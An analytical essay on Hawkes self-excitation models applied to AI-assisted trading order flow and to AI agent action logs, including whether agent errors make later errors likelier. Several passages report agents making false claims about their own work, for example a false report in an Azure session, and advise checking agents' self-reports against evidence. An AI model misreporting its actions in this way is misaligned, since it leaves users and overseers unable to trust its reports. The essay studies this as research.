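The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a private body of firms in wholesale markets, asked practitioners among its members how they use AI. According to FMSB's *AI in Trading* (February 2026), the most common use is in small modules of larger automated systems. One example is a program that buys a large block of shares over a day, aiming for the market's volume-weighted average price. An AI model may forecast prices and volumes, but conventional code splits the purchase and sends the orders.

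AI is used closer to the market in order routers, which choose an exchange for each order and may also split it. Many firms already used such routers at scale before the recent advances in AI. Language models are further from the market. FMSB knew of no generative AI in direct trading, and it describes autonomous interaction between AI systems as "not yet a reality". However, it lists trading bots that act on a person's behalf among the uses firms are exploring.

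Human traders supervise these systems and can intervene. Checks outside the AI model also enforce limits on prices, order sizes and positions before its orders reach the market. These limits restrict what one firm's model can do, but a feedback loop could run through several firms without any of them exceeding its own limits.

This account comes from the industry, and trading firms have an interest in describing their controls as adequate. It is based on discussions and gives no figure for the share of orders that AI influences. Some firms may also have expanded their use of AI since February. Any figure would depend on how AI is defined. FMSB excludes ordinary regressions and simple decision trees, and notes that some people don't count machine learning as AI.

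### Orders without labels

Public order data show when an order arrived and how it changed the book, but not who or what sent it. A kernel fitted to such data is therefore an average over all senders. In an invented example, a fitted branching ratio of 0.7 could mean that every order triggers 0.7 others on average. It could also mean that a fifth of the orders come from AI systems and trigger 1.5 others each, while the rest trigger 0.5 each, since 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7. The fitted ratio alone can't show whether AI orders trigger more orders than the rest do.

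Labeling orders as AI-driven would be of limited help, because it isn't clear which orders should count. In the share-buying program above, AI supplies the forecast and conventional code sends the orders. Those orders excite one another in a fitted model because they are pieces of one purchase. If the firm replaced its neural network with a simple regression, the timing of the orders would change slightly, but the program would still split the purchase into a series of them.

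Order splitting is the main rival explanation for self-excitation, and it works the same way whether a person, a fixed schedule or a learned model determines the split. Another is human herding, in which people watch the same screen and copy one another. Herding is too slow to produce a peak at 0.3 milliseconds, but it could contribute to the part of the kernel that lasts for seconds or minutes, as could a slow execution program. A long delay between two orders therefore doesn't show that a person was reacting, although a very short one can rule that out.

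### Market makers that react to one another

One way around the missing labels is to model how trading algorithms behave and derive the order flow they would produce. Ramachandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Market Making Can Lead to Rough Volatility Through the Order Book*, does this for market makers, the traders who keep offers in the book for others to accept. The model contains only market makers, and no order ever trades. Each market maker is represented by "desks", one for each side of the book, which can only move their orders closer to the mid-price or further away.

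Time runs in steps, and each step goes as follows.

1. The mid-price moves towards the side of the book with less volume near it.
2. Each desk updates two running averages over its own horizon of T steps. One tracks the recent trend of the mid-price. The other, U, tracks recent activity.
3. Each desk acts with probability p₀ + βU, up to a maximum of 1. The constant p₀ stands for information from outside the market, and β for how strongly desks respond to one another's activity.
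4. A desk that acts moves each of its orders a fraction γ of the way towards a target distance from the mid-price. It also shifts the orders a little in the direction of the trend.
5. These moves change the volume near the mid-price. The sum of their sizes, each measured by its effect on the next price move, is the activity I, which enters U in the next step.

The running average follows the rule U ← U + (I − U)/T. If T is 100, one unit of activity raises U by 0.01 in the next step, and this contribution then shrinks by one percent per step. Summed over all later steps, it comes to one unit. So if κ is the activity that would result if every desk acted at once, one unit of activity directly adds βκ units later on. For desks with a single horizon, the kernel at a delay of s steps is

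φ(s) = βκ (1/T)(1 − 1/T)^(s−1).

This is an exponential kernel in discrete time, and βκ is its branching ratio. The average probability of acting is p₀/(1 − βκ). If outside information alone would make a desk act in 1% of steps, and βκ is 0.8, desks act in 5% of steps.

Real kernels look more like power laws than exponentials. The model produces an approximate power law by mixing horizons, each of which contributes its own exponential. If the volume held by desks with horizon T falls as T^(−α), the exponentials add up to a kernel that decays as 1/t^(1+α) between the shortest and the longest horizon. With α = 0.6, desks with a horizon ten times as long hold about a quarter as much volume. About three horizons per tenfold range are enough to keep the sum within one part in ten thousand of an exact power law.

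This is a neat derivation of the kernel's shape but a poor explanation of why self-excitation exists, because step 3 already assumes it. If β is zero, the kernel vanishes even though the desks still adjust their orders. Ramachandran justifies step 3 partly by citing studies of S&P futures that found self-excitation in the first place. The power law also depends on an assumption about how volume is spread across horizons.

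The link to AI is also weak. The model describes automated market makers that watch one another, with or without AI. The desks don't learn anything. Their targets come from an unspecified "oracle", and a very simple program can move part of the way to a target. The model does resemble neural network training in two ways. Step 4 is a gradient step, the operation that trains these networks, and the random choice of which desks act resembles the random batches of data used in training.

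### Simulated desks and Binance orders

Ramachandran first checked the derivation on simulated desks. The most direct check was to run the same market twice with the same random numbers, adding a little extra activity to one run. Averaged over 600 pairs of runs, the response stayed within 2 percent of the prediction at delays from one step to 1,713. The comparison shows that the extra activity caused the later activity in the simulation, though nobody can rerun a real market this way.

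Another simulation kept β fixed and moved the desks' targets. The branching ratio was 0.22 when the most common target was four units from the mid-price, rose to 0.55 at one unit, and fell to 0.41 at half a unit. Orders near the mid-price affect it more, but they stay closer to their targets, so each adjustment is smaller. In this model, the same trading rules can therefore produce different amounts of self-excitation depending on where the orders are in the book.

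The comparison with real data relies on the Hurst parameter H, which measures how jagged a path is. A random walk has H = 0.5, and lower values mean a more jagged path. In theory, the trading activity of many desks has H = α − 0.5 when the branching ratio is close to 1. With α = 0.7, the simulation gave H = 0.22, close to the predicted 0.20. With α = 0.6, it gave 0.15, against a prediction of 0.10. When all desks shared one horizon, H was 0.47, almost that of a random walk, so the extra jaggedness depends on having many horizons.

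The real data cover about 790 million orders on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, from April to October 2026. They include six markets: bitcoin, ether and SOL, each traded directly and as a perpetual future, which has no expiry date. Trading activity had an H between 0.07 and 0.09 in all six. The fitted branching ratios were close to 1, with lower confidence limits between 0.945 and 0.998.

Three things weaken this evidence. First, the data record trades by people and programs that accepted existing offers, whereas the model contains only market makers who never trade. Second, the fitted α was between 0.39 and 0.50, and the formula for H holds only above 0.5, so Ramachandran had to compare the markets with further simulations instead. Those simulations agreed with the data only if the desks' memory reached beyond a day. Third, the kernel from the desk model fitted clearly better than a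 plain power law in three markets, but no better in the other three.

Ramachandran's branching ratios may also be too high. Ramachandran estimated them from the spectrum of the trade counts, which shows how much of the counts' variation is fast and how much is slow, and assumed a constant baseline within each eight-hour segment. If the baseline changes within a segment, the estimate can move towards 1, as the dispute over S&P futures showed.

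The order books of the three perpetual futures show what market makers do, so they allow a test closer to the model. The test used snapshots, taken every 30 seconds for a month, of the volume waiting between 1 and 5 percent from the mid-price, a range that trades almost never reach. If the price moves and every order stays where it is, the volume at each distance from the mid-price changes by a known amount. The first row of the table gives the actual change as a share of that amount.

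| | Bitcoin | Ether | SOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual change as a share of the change if no order moved | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Estimated time for orders to move back, in seconds | 12 | 20 | 21 |
| H of changes in the book | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.054 |
| H of trading activity | 0.078 | 0.079 | 0.046 |

Market makers evidently move their orders within seconds to follow the price, as step 4 assumes. When volume rose at one distance, it tended to fall at the next, which suggests they were moving orders and not just adding and removing them independently.

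The model predicts that the last two rows should be equal, but they are close only for SOL. The size of the changes in the book also followed trading activity much more loosely than in the simulations, with correlations of about 0.5 instead of 0.98. The test therefore supports the rule for moving orders, but provides little evidence about step 3, the rule that creates the self-excitation. Testing that rule would require checking whether individual market makers act more often after others have acted, even when the price has hardly moved.

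### Core orders and reactions

The only traders in Ramachandran's model are market makers, so it can't explain why purchases follow purchases. *A unified theory of order flow, market impact, and volatility* (Muhle-Karbe, Ouazzani Chahdi and colleagues, 2026) starts from that pattern and divides trades into core orders, which investors place for their own reasons, and reactions to other trades.

Core purchases and core sales are two separate Hawkes processes, each with its own baseline. Their self-excitation mainly represents order splitting and trend-following strategies. Reactions have no baseline, so every reaction traces back to a core order. A purchase raises the rate of reaction purchases through one kernel and the rate of reaction sales through another. The first kernel might represent traders who follow the price, and the second might represent traders who rebalance their holdings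 or trade against the move.

Muhle-Karbe and colleagues assume that reactions respond to core orders and to other reactions in the same way, because trading is anonymous and traders can't easily tell the two apart. Researchers with public data have the same difficulty. The paper's method is to infer the core flow from how patterns in the total flow change with the time scale, without sorting individual orders into the two groups.

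The main result is that one number, H₀, determines several properties of the market. H₀ is the Hurst parameter of the core flow and measures how persistently purchases follow purchases and sales follow sales. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues estimated it from trades in 40 stocks between 2021 and 2024.

| | Formula | Value if H₀ = 0.75 | Estimate from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases minus sales (persistent part) | H₀ | 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.80 |
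| Total volume | H₀ − 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| Volatility | 2H₀ − 3/2 | 0 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Effect of a large order on the price, as a power of its size | 2 − 2H₀ | 0.5 | About 0.5 |

The top three rows are Hurst parameters, and the estimates in the last two come from earlier studies. The agreement is impressive for a model with one free parameter, though the range for volume is wide. Like the desk model, this one assumes a branching ratio that approaches 1, here for the core orders. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues use Hawkes processes mainly because they fit order arrivals well, not because of a theory of how traders behave.

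Both models produce jagged trading activity, but for different reasons. In the first, market makers watch one another and nobody splits an order. In the second, the persistence of the core flow, which comes partly from order splitting, determines how jagged the volume is. We therefore can't identify the mechanism from jagged activity alone. The persistence of purchases and sales favours the second model, but only because the first includes no trades.

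Neither layer of the second model corresponds to AI. A learned execution program that splits a pension fund's purchase produces core orders, while a learned market-making program produces reactions, as do people who see the price rise and join in. Even a perfect separation of the two layers would show only why the orders were sent, not whether AI sent them.

### Can a kernel identify types of trader?

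Poignard and Potiron try to learn about traders from the kernel itself. They fit a sum of three exponentials to trades in Apple, Meta and the oil company EOG Resources on 249 days of 2017, and interpret each exponential as a type of trader. They attribute the exponential with the smallest initial height to fundamental traders, who study economic data and company accounts to make long-term investments, and the other two to high-frequency traders with different equipment.

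Their average maximum likelihood estimates can be used to check these names. For an exponential kernel αe^(−βt), the mean delay is 1/β and the average number of trades triggered is α/β.

| Exponential | Apple | Meta | EOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fundamental" | 9.4 ms, 0.17 trades | 9.6 ms, 0.19 trades | 72 ms, 0.17 trades |
| Slower high-frequency | 0.37 ms, 0.24 trades | 0.28 ms, 0.19 trades | 1.9 ms, 0.20 trades |
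| Faster high-frequency | 0.010 ms, 0.24 trades | 0.010 ms, 0.22 trades | 0.11 ms, 0.43 trades |

A delay of nine milliseconds, or even the 72 milliseconds for EOG, is too short for a person to see a trade and respond to it. All three exponentials must therefore describe automated activity, or several trades that resulted from one decision. The second explanation is especially plausible for the ten-microsecond delays in Apple and Meta, since one large market order can trade against several waiting offers almost at once. If the fit includes the activity of long-term investors at all, it is probably in the baseline, along with everything else that happens too slowly for the three exponentials.

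The exponentials' initial heights are also misleading. For Apple, the fastest exponential starts more than a thousand times as high as the slowest, but it triggers only about 1.4 times as many trades because it fades quickly. Poignard and Potiron tested whether the heights were equal and rejected this on at least 93 percent of days. But exponentials that approximate a single power law also need very different heights, so the test would reject equality even with only one type of trader.

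A more basic objection is that in the fitted model, every trade triggers others through all three exponentials, whoever made it. The exponentials could at most represent three speeds of response, not three groups of traders whose trades have different effects. Even the number three is uncertain, because adding a fourth exponential improved some of the predictions. The study therefore can't show how many traders use fast algorithms, let alone how many use AI.

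### What would separate the causes

Exchanges know which member sent each order, and account-level records would separate some of the explanations. If most orders that follow a purchase come from the same account, order splitting is the likely cause. If they come from other accounts, either those traders reacted to the purchase or several traders received the same signal at once. Such records would also allow a direct test of Ramachandran's third step.

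They still wouldn't isolate the effect of AI. That would require a firm to switch between a learned model and a conventional one at random times, and researchers to compare how other accounts responded to its orders under each model. The timing has to be random because firms may otherwise change models when markets change. Comparing the years before and after a firm adopted AI would be much weaker evidence, since data connections, trading rules and the mix of traders also changed over those years.

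## What do the action logs of AI agents look like as event streams?

Agents often act in bursts, but much of the clustering in their logs has ordinary causes, such as timers, slow tools and the way software records events. These causes are easier to check for in agent logs than in public order data, because an agent's log usually shows which session an action belongs to and what each tool returned.

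### Three public collections

Agent logs contain both structured data and free text, as Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*. The software around the agent records times, model names and links between steps as structured data. The prompts, answers and tool results are mostly free text.

AgentLogs and TraceLab, which supplied earlier examples, are two public collections of such logs. Khelifi, Li and colleagues (2026) built a third, *GH-AWTrace*, from automated workflows on GitHub. A workflow is a standing instruction, for example to sort new bug reports, that starts an agent on a schedule or when something happens in the project.

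| | AgentLogs | TraceLab | GH-AWTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Agents on GitHub's servers | Claude Code and Codex on developers' computers | Agents in automated GitHub workflows |
| Size | 635,886 sessions, 75.6 million entries | 4,265 sessions, 432,510 tool calls | 4.1 million run records, 562,877 logs with content |
| Time stamps | Whole seconds | Every event, with tool times in milliseconds | Log lines, in universal time |
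| Main omissions | The model's name in a quarter of sessions; code commits | All message text, tool inputs and tool outputs | Full prompts; logs for most runs |

AgentLogs is the best of the three for studying errors because it includes the prompts, reasoning text and tool results, even for failed sessions. But Richards and colleagues found that 98.8 percent of the runs used GitHub's own Copilot agent, so a kernel fitted to them mostly describes one product. TraceLab comes from its creators' daily work, and a newer version from Zhu and colleagues has 8,058 sessions, still from only 52 people. *SWE-chat* (2026) also has full sessions from real users, but developers had to install a logging tool and publish its records, which Richards and colleagues think favours successful sessions.

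Missing logs are a serious problem for a Hawkes model, because a period without events counts as evidence of low intensity when the model is fitted by likelihood. GitHub deletes workflow logs after at most 90 days. Even within that period, Khelifi and colleagues could not download any log for 821,672 of 2.45 million runs, and another 1.07 million downloads were empty. Most of the empty logs they checked came from runs in which GitHub had skipped every job. An hour without events in this collection can therefore mean either that no agent acted or that no record survived.

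### From log to event stream

The modeller first chooses the event types. About 40 percent of the tool calls in AgentLogs read, search or edit files, and 37 percent run shell commands, so these are natural types to start with. Using one type per tool is rarely practical. Claude used 54 tools in TraceLab, which would require 2,916 kernels, even though three tools accounted for more than 80 percent of the calls. A call and its result are better counted as one event, because nearly every call has a result and the strongest kernel would otherwise only show that results follow calls.

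Errors are harder to define. Programs return an exit code of zero if they report no problem, but Yan and colleagues describe an agent that called the shell without giving it a command and still got a zero. A nonzero code may only mean that a test worked and found a bug. The agent's own account isn't reliable either. AI Digest's *Request access to the AI Village dataset*, which covers a long-running group of agents, advises researchers to treat an agent's reports as claims to check against the screenshots.

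The next step is to merge entries that belong to the same event. AgentLogs stores the model's output in chunks as it arrives, so one message can fill many entries and look like a burst of events. Yan and colleagues merge these chunks, along with duplicate telemetry, before counting events. Some software instead gives separate events the same timestamp. In a bug report for the web system Drupal, *All log entries for a single agent call have same "created" timestamp?*, the user ultimike describes this happening even though the agent worked for several minutes.

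Some events really do happen at the same time, because a model can request several tool calls at once. According to *AgentLens* (2026), agents built with the AutoGen framework often do this early in a task, and the calls then run concurrently. Batches in TraceLab average about 1.4 calls. Spreading each batch over a few milliseconds to separate the calls would distort a Hawkes fit, just as the bundled S&P price updates did. Even if the batches were unrelated to each other, the fit would give a branching ratio of 1 − 1/1.4, or about 0.3. It is safer to count each batch as one event and record its size. Yan and colleagues similarly count several errors of the same type in one decision as a single event.

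The modeller also has to decide where one stream ends and the next begins. In TraceLab, a session is a whole conversation with many requests. In AgentLogs, a session is a single run in a fresh environment, and a conversation can include several sessions. Yan and colleagues reset the excitation to zero at the start of every AgentLogs session, so an error in one run cannot raise the predicted rate in the next, even if both runs are part of the same task.

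Finally, the clock for an event stream can measure time or count decisions. Yan and colleagues measure AgentLogs time in minutes, including set-up and idle time. In their Azure example, the failed read came 5.3 minutes into the session, and the false report came 3.05 minutes and 105 log entries later. For ODCV-Bench, a set of test tasks without a time for each step, they count the agent's decisions instead.

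Step count and wall-clock time can give very different results when a tool is slow. Suppose an agent makes an error and then runs a test suite for 20 minutes. Under an exponential kernel with a time scale of 3.2 minutes, the slowest that Yan and colleagues use, only 0.2 percent of the error's effect remains when the tests finish. But the agent has taken just one step, and the error is probably still in the text that the model reads next. Step count therefore suits errors that spread through an agent's working text. Wall-clock time is needed to compare agents that run at the same time, since they have no common step count, and to measure actions per minute.

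### What sets the gaps between actions?

Between actions, the model may be writing, a tool may be running, or the agent may be waiting for a person. Zhu and colleagues measured all three delays in TraceLab.

| | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes | 5.7 seconds | 13.2 seconds | 22.2 seconds |
| Tool runs | 0.3 seconds | 18.4 seconds | 13.6 seconds |
| Person replies | 1.4 minutes | 46.7 minutes | 20.6 minutes |

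The mean tool time is above the 90th percentile because a few calls take much longer than the rest. For Claude, 70 percent of tool calls last less than a second and account for less than 1 percent of total tool time. Calls longer than a minute make up 4.9 percent of calls but 92 percent of the time. Codex is less extreme, with 3.1 percent of calls taking 61 percent of the time.

Within a request, the typical gap is therefore mostly time the model spends writing, while the longest gaps mostly come from tools. Over all requests, tools take about 60 percent of the response time. This timing is very different from that of a conversation between a person and a chatbot. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) cites server records in which the median time between an agent's model requests was close to zero, compared with two to five seconds for people.

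The gaps between requests are mostly time spent waiting for the user. In TraceLab, this waiting takes up 92 percent of all session time, largely because some users leave sessions open for days. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) likewise found that sessions were idle for far longer than they were active, based on a day of records from three deployed agents. Some of the time recorded for tool calls is also spent waiting for the user. One of Claude's tools asks the user a question, and its call lasts until the user answers. With Codex, about 19 percent of the time between a call and its result falls outside the tool's own running time. Part of this may be users approving commands, but the data don't include approvals, so Zhu and colleagues can't measure how much.

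Similar work can also leave different patterns in the log. Codex moves long jobs into the background and uses a separate tool to check on them or send them input. A slow test can therefore appear as a single long call in a Claude log and as a series of short calls in a Codex log. Fitting a Hawkes model would probably give a higher estimate of self-excitation for the Codex log, although both agents only waited for a test.

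### How bursty are agents?

Two studies seem to disagree about the timing of AI agents' actions. One found strong bursts of activity among agents on a social network, while the other found that simulated agents acted at almost regular intervals.

The simulation is by Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), who describe it in *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents*. They use a standard measure of burstiness,

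B = (σ − m)/(σ + m),

where m is the mean gap between events and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. If all gaps are equal, σ is zero and B is −1. In a Poisson process with a constant rate, σ equals m, so B is 0. As the gaps become more uneven, B approaches 1. Zhang and colleagues call a stream bursty if B is at least 0.3 and a power law describes the gaps significantly better than an exponential distribution.

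Zhang and colleagues simulated 50 volunteers in Shenzhen, China, over 60 days. Every hour from 7:00 to 23:00, a language model decided for each agent whether to join one of the available tasks. None of the agents was bursty, and the median B was −0.14. They call this near-regular, though it is much closer to random timing than to perfect regularity. They attribute it to each hourly decision being almost independent of the last. That explains the lack of bursts, but independent decisions at the observed rate of about one task a day would give a B of about −0.02. The remaining regularity probably comes from other rules in the simulation, such as the one that stops an agent from joining a second task while it is busy.

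They then added a Hawkes process that determined when each agent could act. For every agent and hour, the program drew event times from that agent's intensity. If it drew none, it didn't call the language model. Otherwise the model accepted or rejected the whole cluster and chose a task. The median B rose to 0.37. When the researchers removed the language model and accepted every cluster, B was 0.39, so the bursts came from the Hawkes process.

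The simulation's settings largely produced this result. Zhang and colleagues gave the bursty agents a branching ratio between 0.85 and 0.97 and made the excitation fade in about a tenth of the average gap between events, so that clusters would stay separate. The sample was also small, since only eight agents in the basic Hawkes version had the 20 events needed for classification, and four of them were bursty. The simulation shows that a Hawkes process can produce bursty agents, but it doesn't show that a real agent's actions make its later actions more likely.

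The real agents were on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) took the 100 most active agents that were still active near the end of a 40-day period and pooled the 545,833 gaps between their actions. About 26 percent of the gaps were shorter than a second. The distribution was far from exponential. The share of gaps below a given length differed from the exponential prediction by up to 42 percentage points, which rules out the possibility that all 100 agents acted at the same constant rate.

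This result doesn't rule out a constant rate for each agent, because pooling fast and slow agents also gives too many short gaps and too many long ones. A second result, that 99 of the 100 agents were "irregular", doesn't rule it out either. Zerhoudi and colleagues use this label when the coefficient of variation, σ/m, is at least 0.7, and a constant-rate Poisson process has a value of 1.

The most active agent provides better evidence. It took 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. At a constant rate with that median, they would all have fitted into about 17 minutes. Unless the agent was active for only that long, its rate must have varied greatly.

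The coefficient of variation converts directly into B, which puts both studies on one scale.

| | σ/m | B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gaps | 0 | −1 |
| Threshold for "irregular" on Moltbook | 0.7 | −0.18 |
| Simulated agents, language model only | 0.75 | −0.14 |
| Poisson process with a constant rate | 1 | 0 |
| Simulated agents with a Hawkes process | 2.2 | 0.37 |
| Invented agent that takes 20 actions every half hour | 4.3 | 0.62 |

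Zhang and colleagues call the typical simulated agent near-regular, but it would count as irregular on Moltbook, so part of the disagreement is only about terminology. The rest probably comes from how many actions an agent can take each time it wakes up. In the basic simulation, an agent could join at most one task per hour. Moltbook's standard set-up wakes an agent every 30 minutes and gives it a checklist, which can lead to several comments and posts in a row. The sub-second gaps suggest that some agents also ran scripts that sent many actions at once.

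The last row of the table shows how strong this effect can be. The invented agent wakes exactly every 30 minutes, takes 20 actions two seconds apart, and stops. Its schedule is fixed, yet its B is higher than that of the agents whose actions follow a Hawkes process.

### Clustering without self-excitation

A high B doesn't prove that events trigger one another. The formula uses only the mean and standard deviation of the gaps, so shuffling the gaps wouldn't change it. A Hawkes model uses more information but can still mislead. In a model fitted to the invented agent's log, each group of 20 actions would probably appear as a family, with a branching ratio of 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. But a timer started every group, and cancelling the first action might not have prevented the other 19.

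The usual agent loop also produces clusters. In TraceLab, one request leads to 8.8 model calls on average. If the calls from each request count as one family, their branching ratio is 1 − 1/8.8, or about 0.89, which is as high as many estimates for markets. The links are causal, since each tool result leads to the next model call. But agents normally work this way, so a ratio of 0.89 for all model calls would not be a sign of trouble.

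Other clusters have causes outside the agents. On Moltbook, comments peaked at 2.2 million a day in early February 2026. A week later, agents were writing up to 148,897 posts a day but fewer than 10,000 comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues trace both shifts to changes in the platform's instructions to its agents. User demand varies too. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that requests to most models came in bursts, and that busy periods tended to follow busy periods.

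A change in record-keeping can also look like a burst. Daily sessions in AgentLogs jump during two weeks in late November 2025. Of the 54,299 sessions in that period, 35,080 are requests for code review, which are rare at other times. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly logged these requests as agent sessions. A model fitted to data that includes those weeks could falsely show strong self-excitation because of this change.

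Zhang and colleagues also tested records of human volunteers in Shenzhen and found that 80 percent of the bursty ones were self-exciting. But they compared the Hawkes model only with a constant-rate Poisson process, so a changing baseline could be mistaken for self-excitation, as in the S&P dispute. When they first fitted the model to the full 3.6 years, the median branching ratio was 0.92, which they attribute to changing conditions during the pandemic.

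Agent logs often include outside causes, which allows a stricter test of whether earlier events trigger later ones. Khelifi and colleagues have the trigger for each workflow run, and schedules started the runs that produced 45 percent of their non-empty logs. In one log, the model provider rejected the agent's credentials, the software retried once, and authentication failed again. With only the times of the two failures, a modeller could mistake this access problem for one failure triggering another. To avoid this, they can add schedules, triggers and known outages to the baseline, and then check whether earlier events still improve predictions on held-out data.

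## Does one agent error make the next more likely?

Recent errors help predict an agent's next ones, at least in the two collections of agent runs that Yan and colleagues tested. Whether one error causes the next is less clear, because a hard task can produce a string of errors that don't affect one another. Experiments that plant errors in a model's history do find a causal effect, but in the one study that measured both this effect and the raw association, the effect was much smaller. Another study found no effect in reasoning models.

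### Errors in GitHub sessions

The first collection is a sample of 163 sessions from AgentLogs, the GitHub data that Richards and colleagues assembled. The sessions come from five software projects and contain 161 errors, of which 111 are state errors (false claims) and 50 are action errors (invalid actions). Yan and colleagues fitted a separate model to each project, measuring time in minutes.

Past errors enter the model through filters, which are the running totals used for exponential kernels. Each error type has four filters, with time scales of 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2 minutes, and an error of that type adds one to each of them. In the Azure session, the false claim about npm came 3.05 minutes after the failed read. By then, the read's contributions to its four filters had decayed from 1 to 0.02, 0.15, 0.28 and 0.39.

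The intensity of type-i errors is

λ_i(t) = μ_i(t) + max(0, Σ_j Σ_q Q_ijq Z_jq(t)),

where Z_jq is the filter for error type j with time scale q, and Q_ijq is its weight. The weights can be negative, so the effect of an error can build up before it fades. But the maximum stops the history term from going below zero, so past errors can never make an agent safer than its baseline. The baseline μ_i depends on the age of the session and the kind of language model. The comparison model has the same baseline, fitted afresh, and no error history.

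Yan and colleagues fitted both models to 85 earlier sessions with 109 errors and tested them on 78 later sessions with 52 errors. The history model has 24 parameters per project, or 120 in all, which is more than the 109 errors it was fitted to. A penalty on large weights limits how much noise the model can fit.

On the later sessions, the history model gained 15.3 nats over the comparison model, with a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 25.2. Predicting when errors occur accounted for 10.0 nats, and predicting their type for 5.2. A model gains one nat at an error if its intensity there is 2.7 times the other model's, and loses one nat for each error it predicts beyond the other model's total for the test period. A gain of 15.3 nats makes the test data about four million times as probable under the history model, but averaged over the 52 errors, the gain is only 0.29 nats per error, a factor of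 1.34.

### How solid is the gain?

Only 23 of the 52 test errors followed an earlier error in the same session, and those 23 came from eight sessions. For the other 29, the filters were at zero, so history could not improve the prediction. Sessions with a single error still test the model, because its score drops when it predicts further errors that do not occur.

The interval comes from resampling the test tasks, and it leaves out several other sources of uncertainty. The labels are provisional, and some rest on evidence that appeared in the log only after the error. Yan and colleagues also kept only sessions in which they could resolve every questionable action and claim, which left 86 of the 209 sessions in their latest round of review. The sessions they dropped may have been more confusing and had a different pattern of errors.

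In an earlier split of the same data, with only 26 test sessions and 20 errors, the gain was 5.8 nats, with a 95 percent interval of −0.5 to 14.4, which includes zero. Yan and colleagues then moved more sessions into the test set and refitted the models, which gave a 95 percent interval of 4.6 to 27.7. They call this result exploratory because they had already explored the data and tried other settings. The gain also varied by project. It was between 4.3 and 6.1 nats in three projects, 0.7 in a fourth and −0.2 in the fifth, c:geo, whose training sessions contained no action errors.

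Idle time can also make errors cluster, even if one error doesn't cause the next. The 163 sessions span 1,438,589 minutes, an average of about six days each, although a few very long sessions probably account for most of that. An error's effect on the filters fades within minutes. If an agent works for 15 minutes and then waits two days, an error shows that the agent is currently working and so could make another. The baseline can account for steady change as a session ages, but not for pauses and restarts. Yan and colleagues list changing activity as a possible cause of clustering. They avoided this problem in their second collection by counting decisions instead of minutes.

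### Failures counted by decision

ODCV-Bench gives agents tasks in which the goal conflicts with a constraint. The data cover 9,017 scored decisions from 950 runs by 12 models in 40 scenarios. The failures are simpler than those in AgentLogs, such as a tool call that lacks a required argument or names a tool that doesn't exist. Agents failed in this way in 270 decisions (3.0 percent), 111 of which came after an earlier failure in the same run.

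The model has three filters, with time scales of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 decisions, and predicts the probability of a failure at each decision. Its baseline accounts for the AI model, the scenario, the prompt version, the number of tool calls and how far the run has progressed. To test it, Yan and colleagues repeatedly held out a fifth of the pairs of AI model and scenario and fitted the predictive models to the rest. Including error history improved predictions for the held-out pairs by 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions, with a 90 percent interval of 1.9 to 7.0.

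An agent that makes one tool call per decision might normally fail 3 percent of the time. After one failure, the risk predicted from the weights fitted to all runs rises to about 10 percent at the next decision, then falls to 7 percent at the second and 5 percent at the third.

Yan and colleagues warn that the coefficients do not represent branching ratios, so adding up these increases would not give one. The penalty shrinks the coefficients, the effect depends on how many tools the agent calls, and a run can end before the effect has faded. The AgentLogs fits don't solve the problem, because they are based on too few errors to estimate the separate effects between types. They therefore can't show whether a failed read tends to lead to a false claim.

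Yan and colleagues also trained a policy for passing control between an agent and a human, but they tested it only in a simulation built on the assumption that errors make further errors more likely.

### Hard tasks look like contagious errors

Suppose that agents have no memory of their errors at all. Half of all sessions are easy, with an error at 1 percent of steps, and half are hard, with an error at 10 percent. Before anything has happened, the chance of an error at the next step is 5.5 percent. Once an error has occurred, the session is ten times as likely to be hard as easy, and the chance at the next step is

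(10/11) × 10% + (1/11) × 1% = 9.2%.

An observer could infer from the error which kind of session this probably was, but the error changed nothing in the session. Among sessions with no error in the first 20 steps, only about 13 percent are hard, and the chance of an error has fallen to 2.2 percent. The predicted risk therefore jumps after an error and declines during error-free stretches, as in a Hawkes process.

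*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes a related point about the curve of success rates falling with task length. A mixture of easier and harder tasks can produce this curve even if the risk of failure within each task is constant, so the curve is not enough to support some analysts' inference that an agent's risk declines as a task goes on.

Differences in difficulty can also account for quite strong associations between errors. In the reasoning traces that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) examined, the error rate was 3.1 percent after a correct step and 8.9 percent after an error. If 78 percent of traces had a constant error rate of 1 percent and the rest had one of 11.3 percent, the rates would be 3.1 and 8.8 percent, even though no error affected later steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result for SWE-agent, a coding agent, running on GPT-4. Its edits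 eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit. Failed edits may have made the next ones worse, or they may have occurred mostly in code that was hard to edit.

The ODCV-Bench scores contain a clue that difficulty matters there too.

| | Log likelihood without history | Log likelihood with history | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to all runs and scored on the same runs | −947.4 | −935.3 | 12.2 |
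| Scored on held-out runs | −1,052.3 | −1,014.2 | 38.1 |

A model's advantage over a baseline usually shrinks on new data, but here it tripled. When the baseline is fitted to every run, it already has good estimates of how hard each scenario is and how reliable each model is. For a held-out pair of scenario and model, it has to combine other models' results in that scenario with this model's results elsewhere. If the pair is unusually difficult, the baseline's estimate misses this, but the first failure indicates it. We would expect the pattern in the table if error history partly stands in for missing information about difficulty.

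A better comparison would give each session its own baseline error rate, which the model would update as errors arrive. If difficulty is constant within a session, an error fifty steps ago is as informative as one that has just happened, whereas in a Hawkes process recent errors matter more. Yan and colleagues did not include such a baseline, and their filters are all short, so they can't tell whether a longer memory would have predicted better. Even this comparison would not show whether one error causes another, since a difficult stretch in the middle of a task could also make errors cluster. Testing that requires changing the history of errors while keeping the task the same.

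### Planting errors in the history

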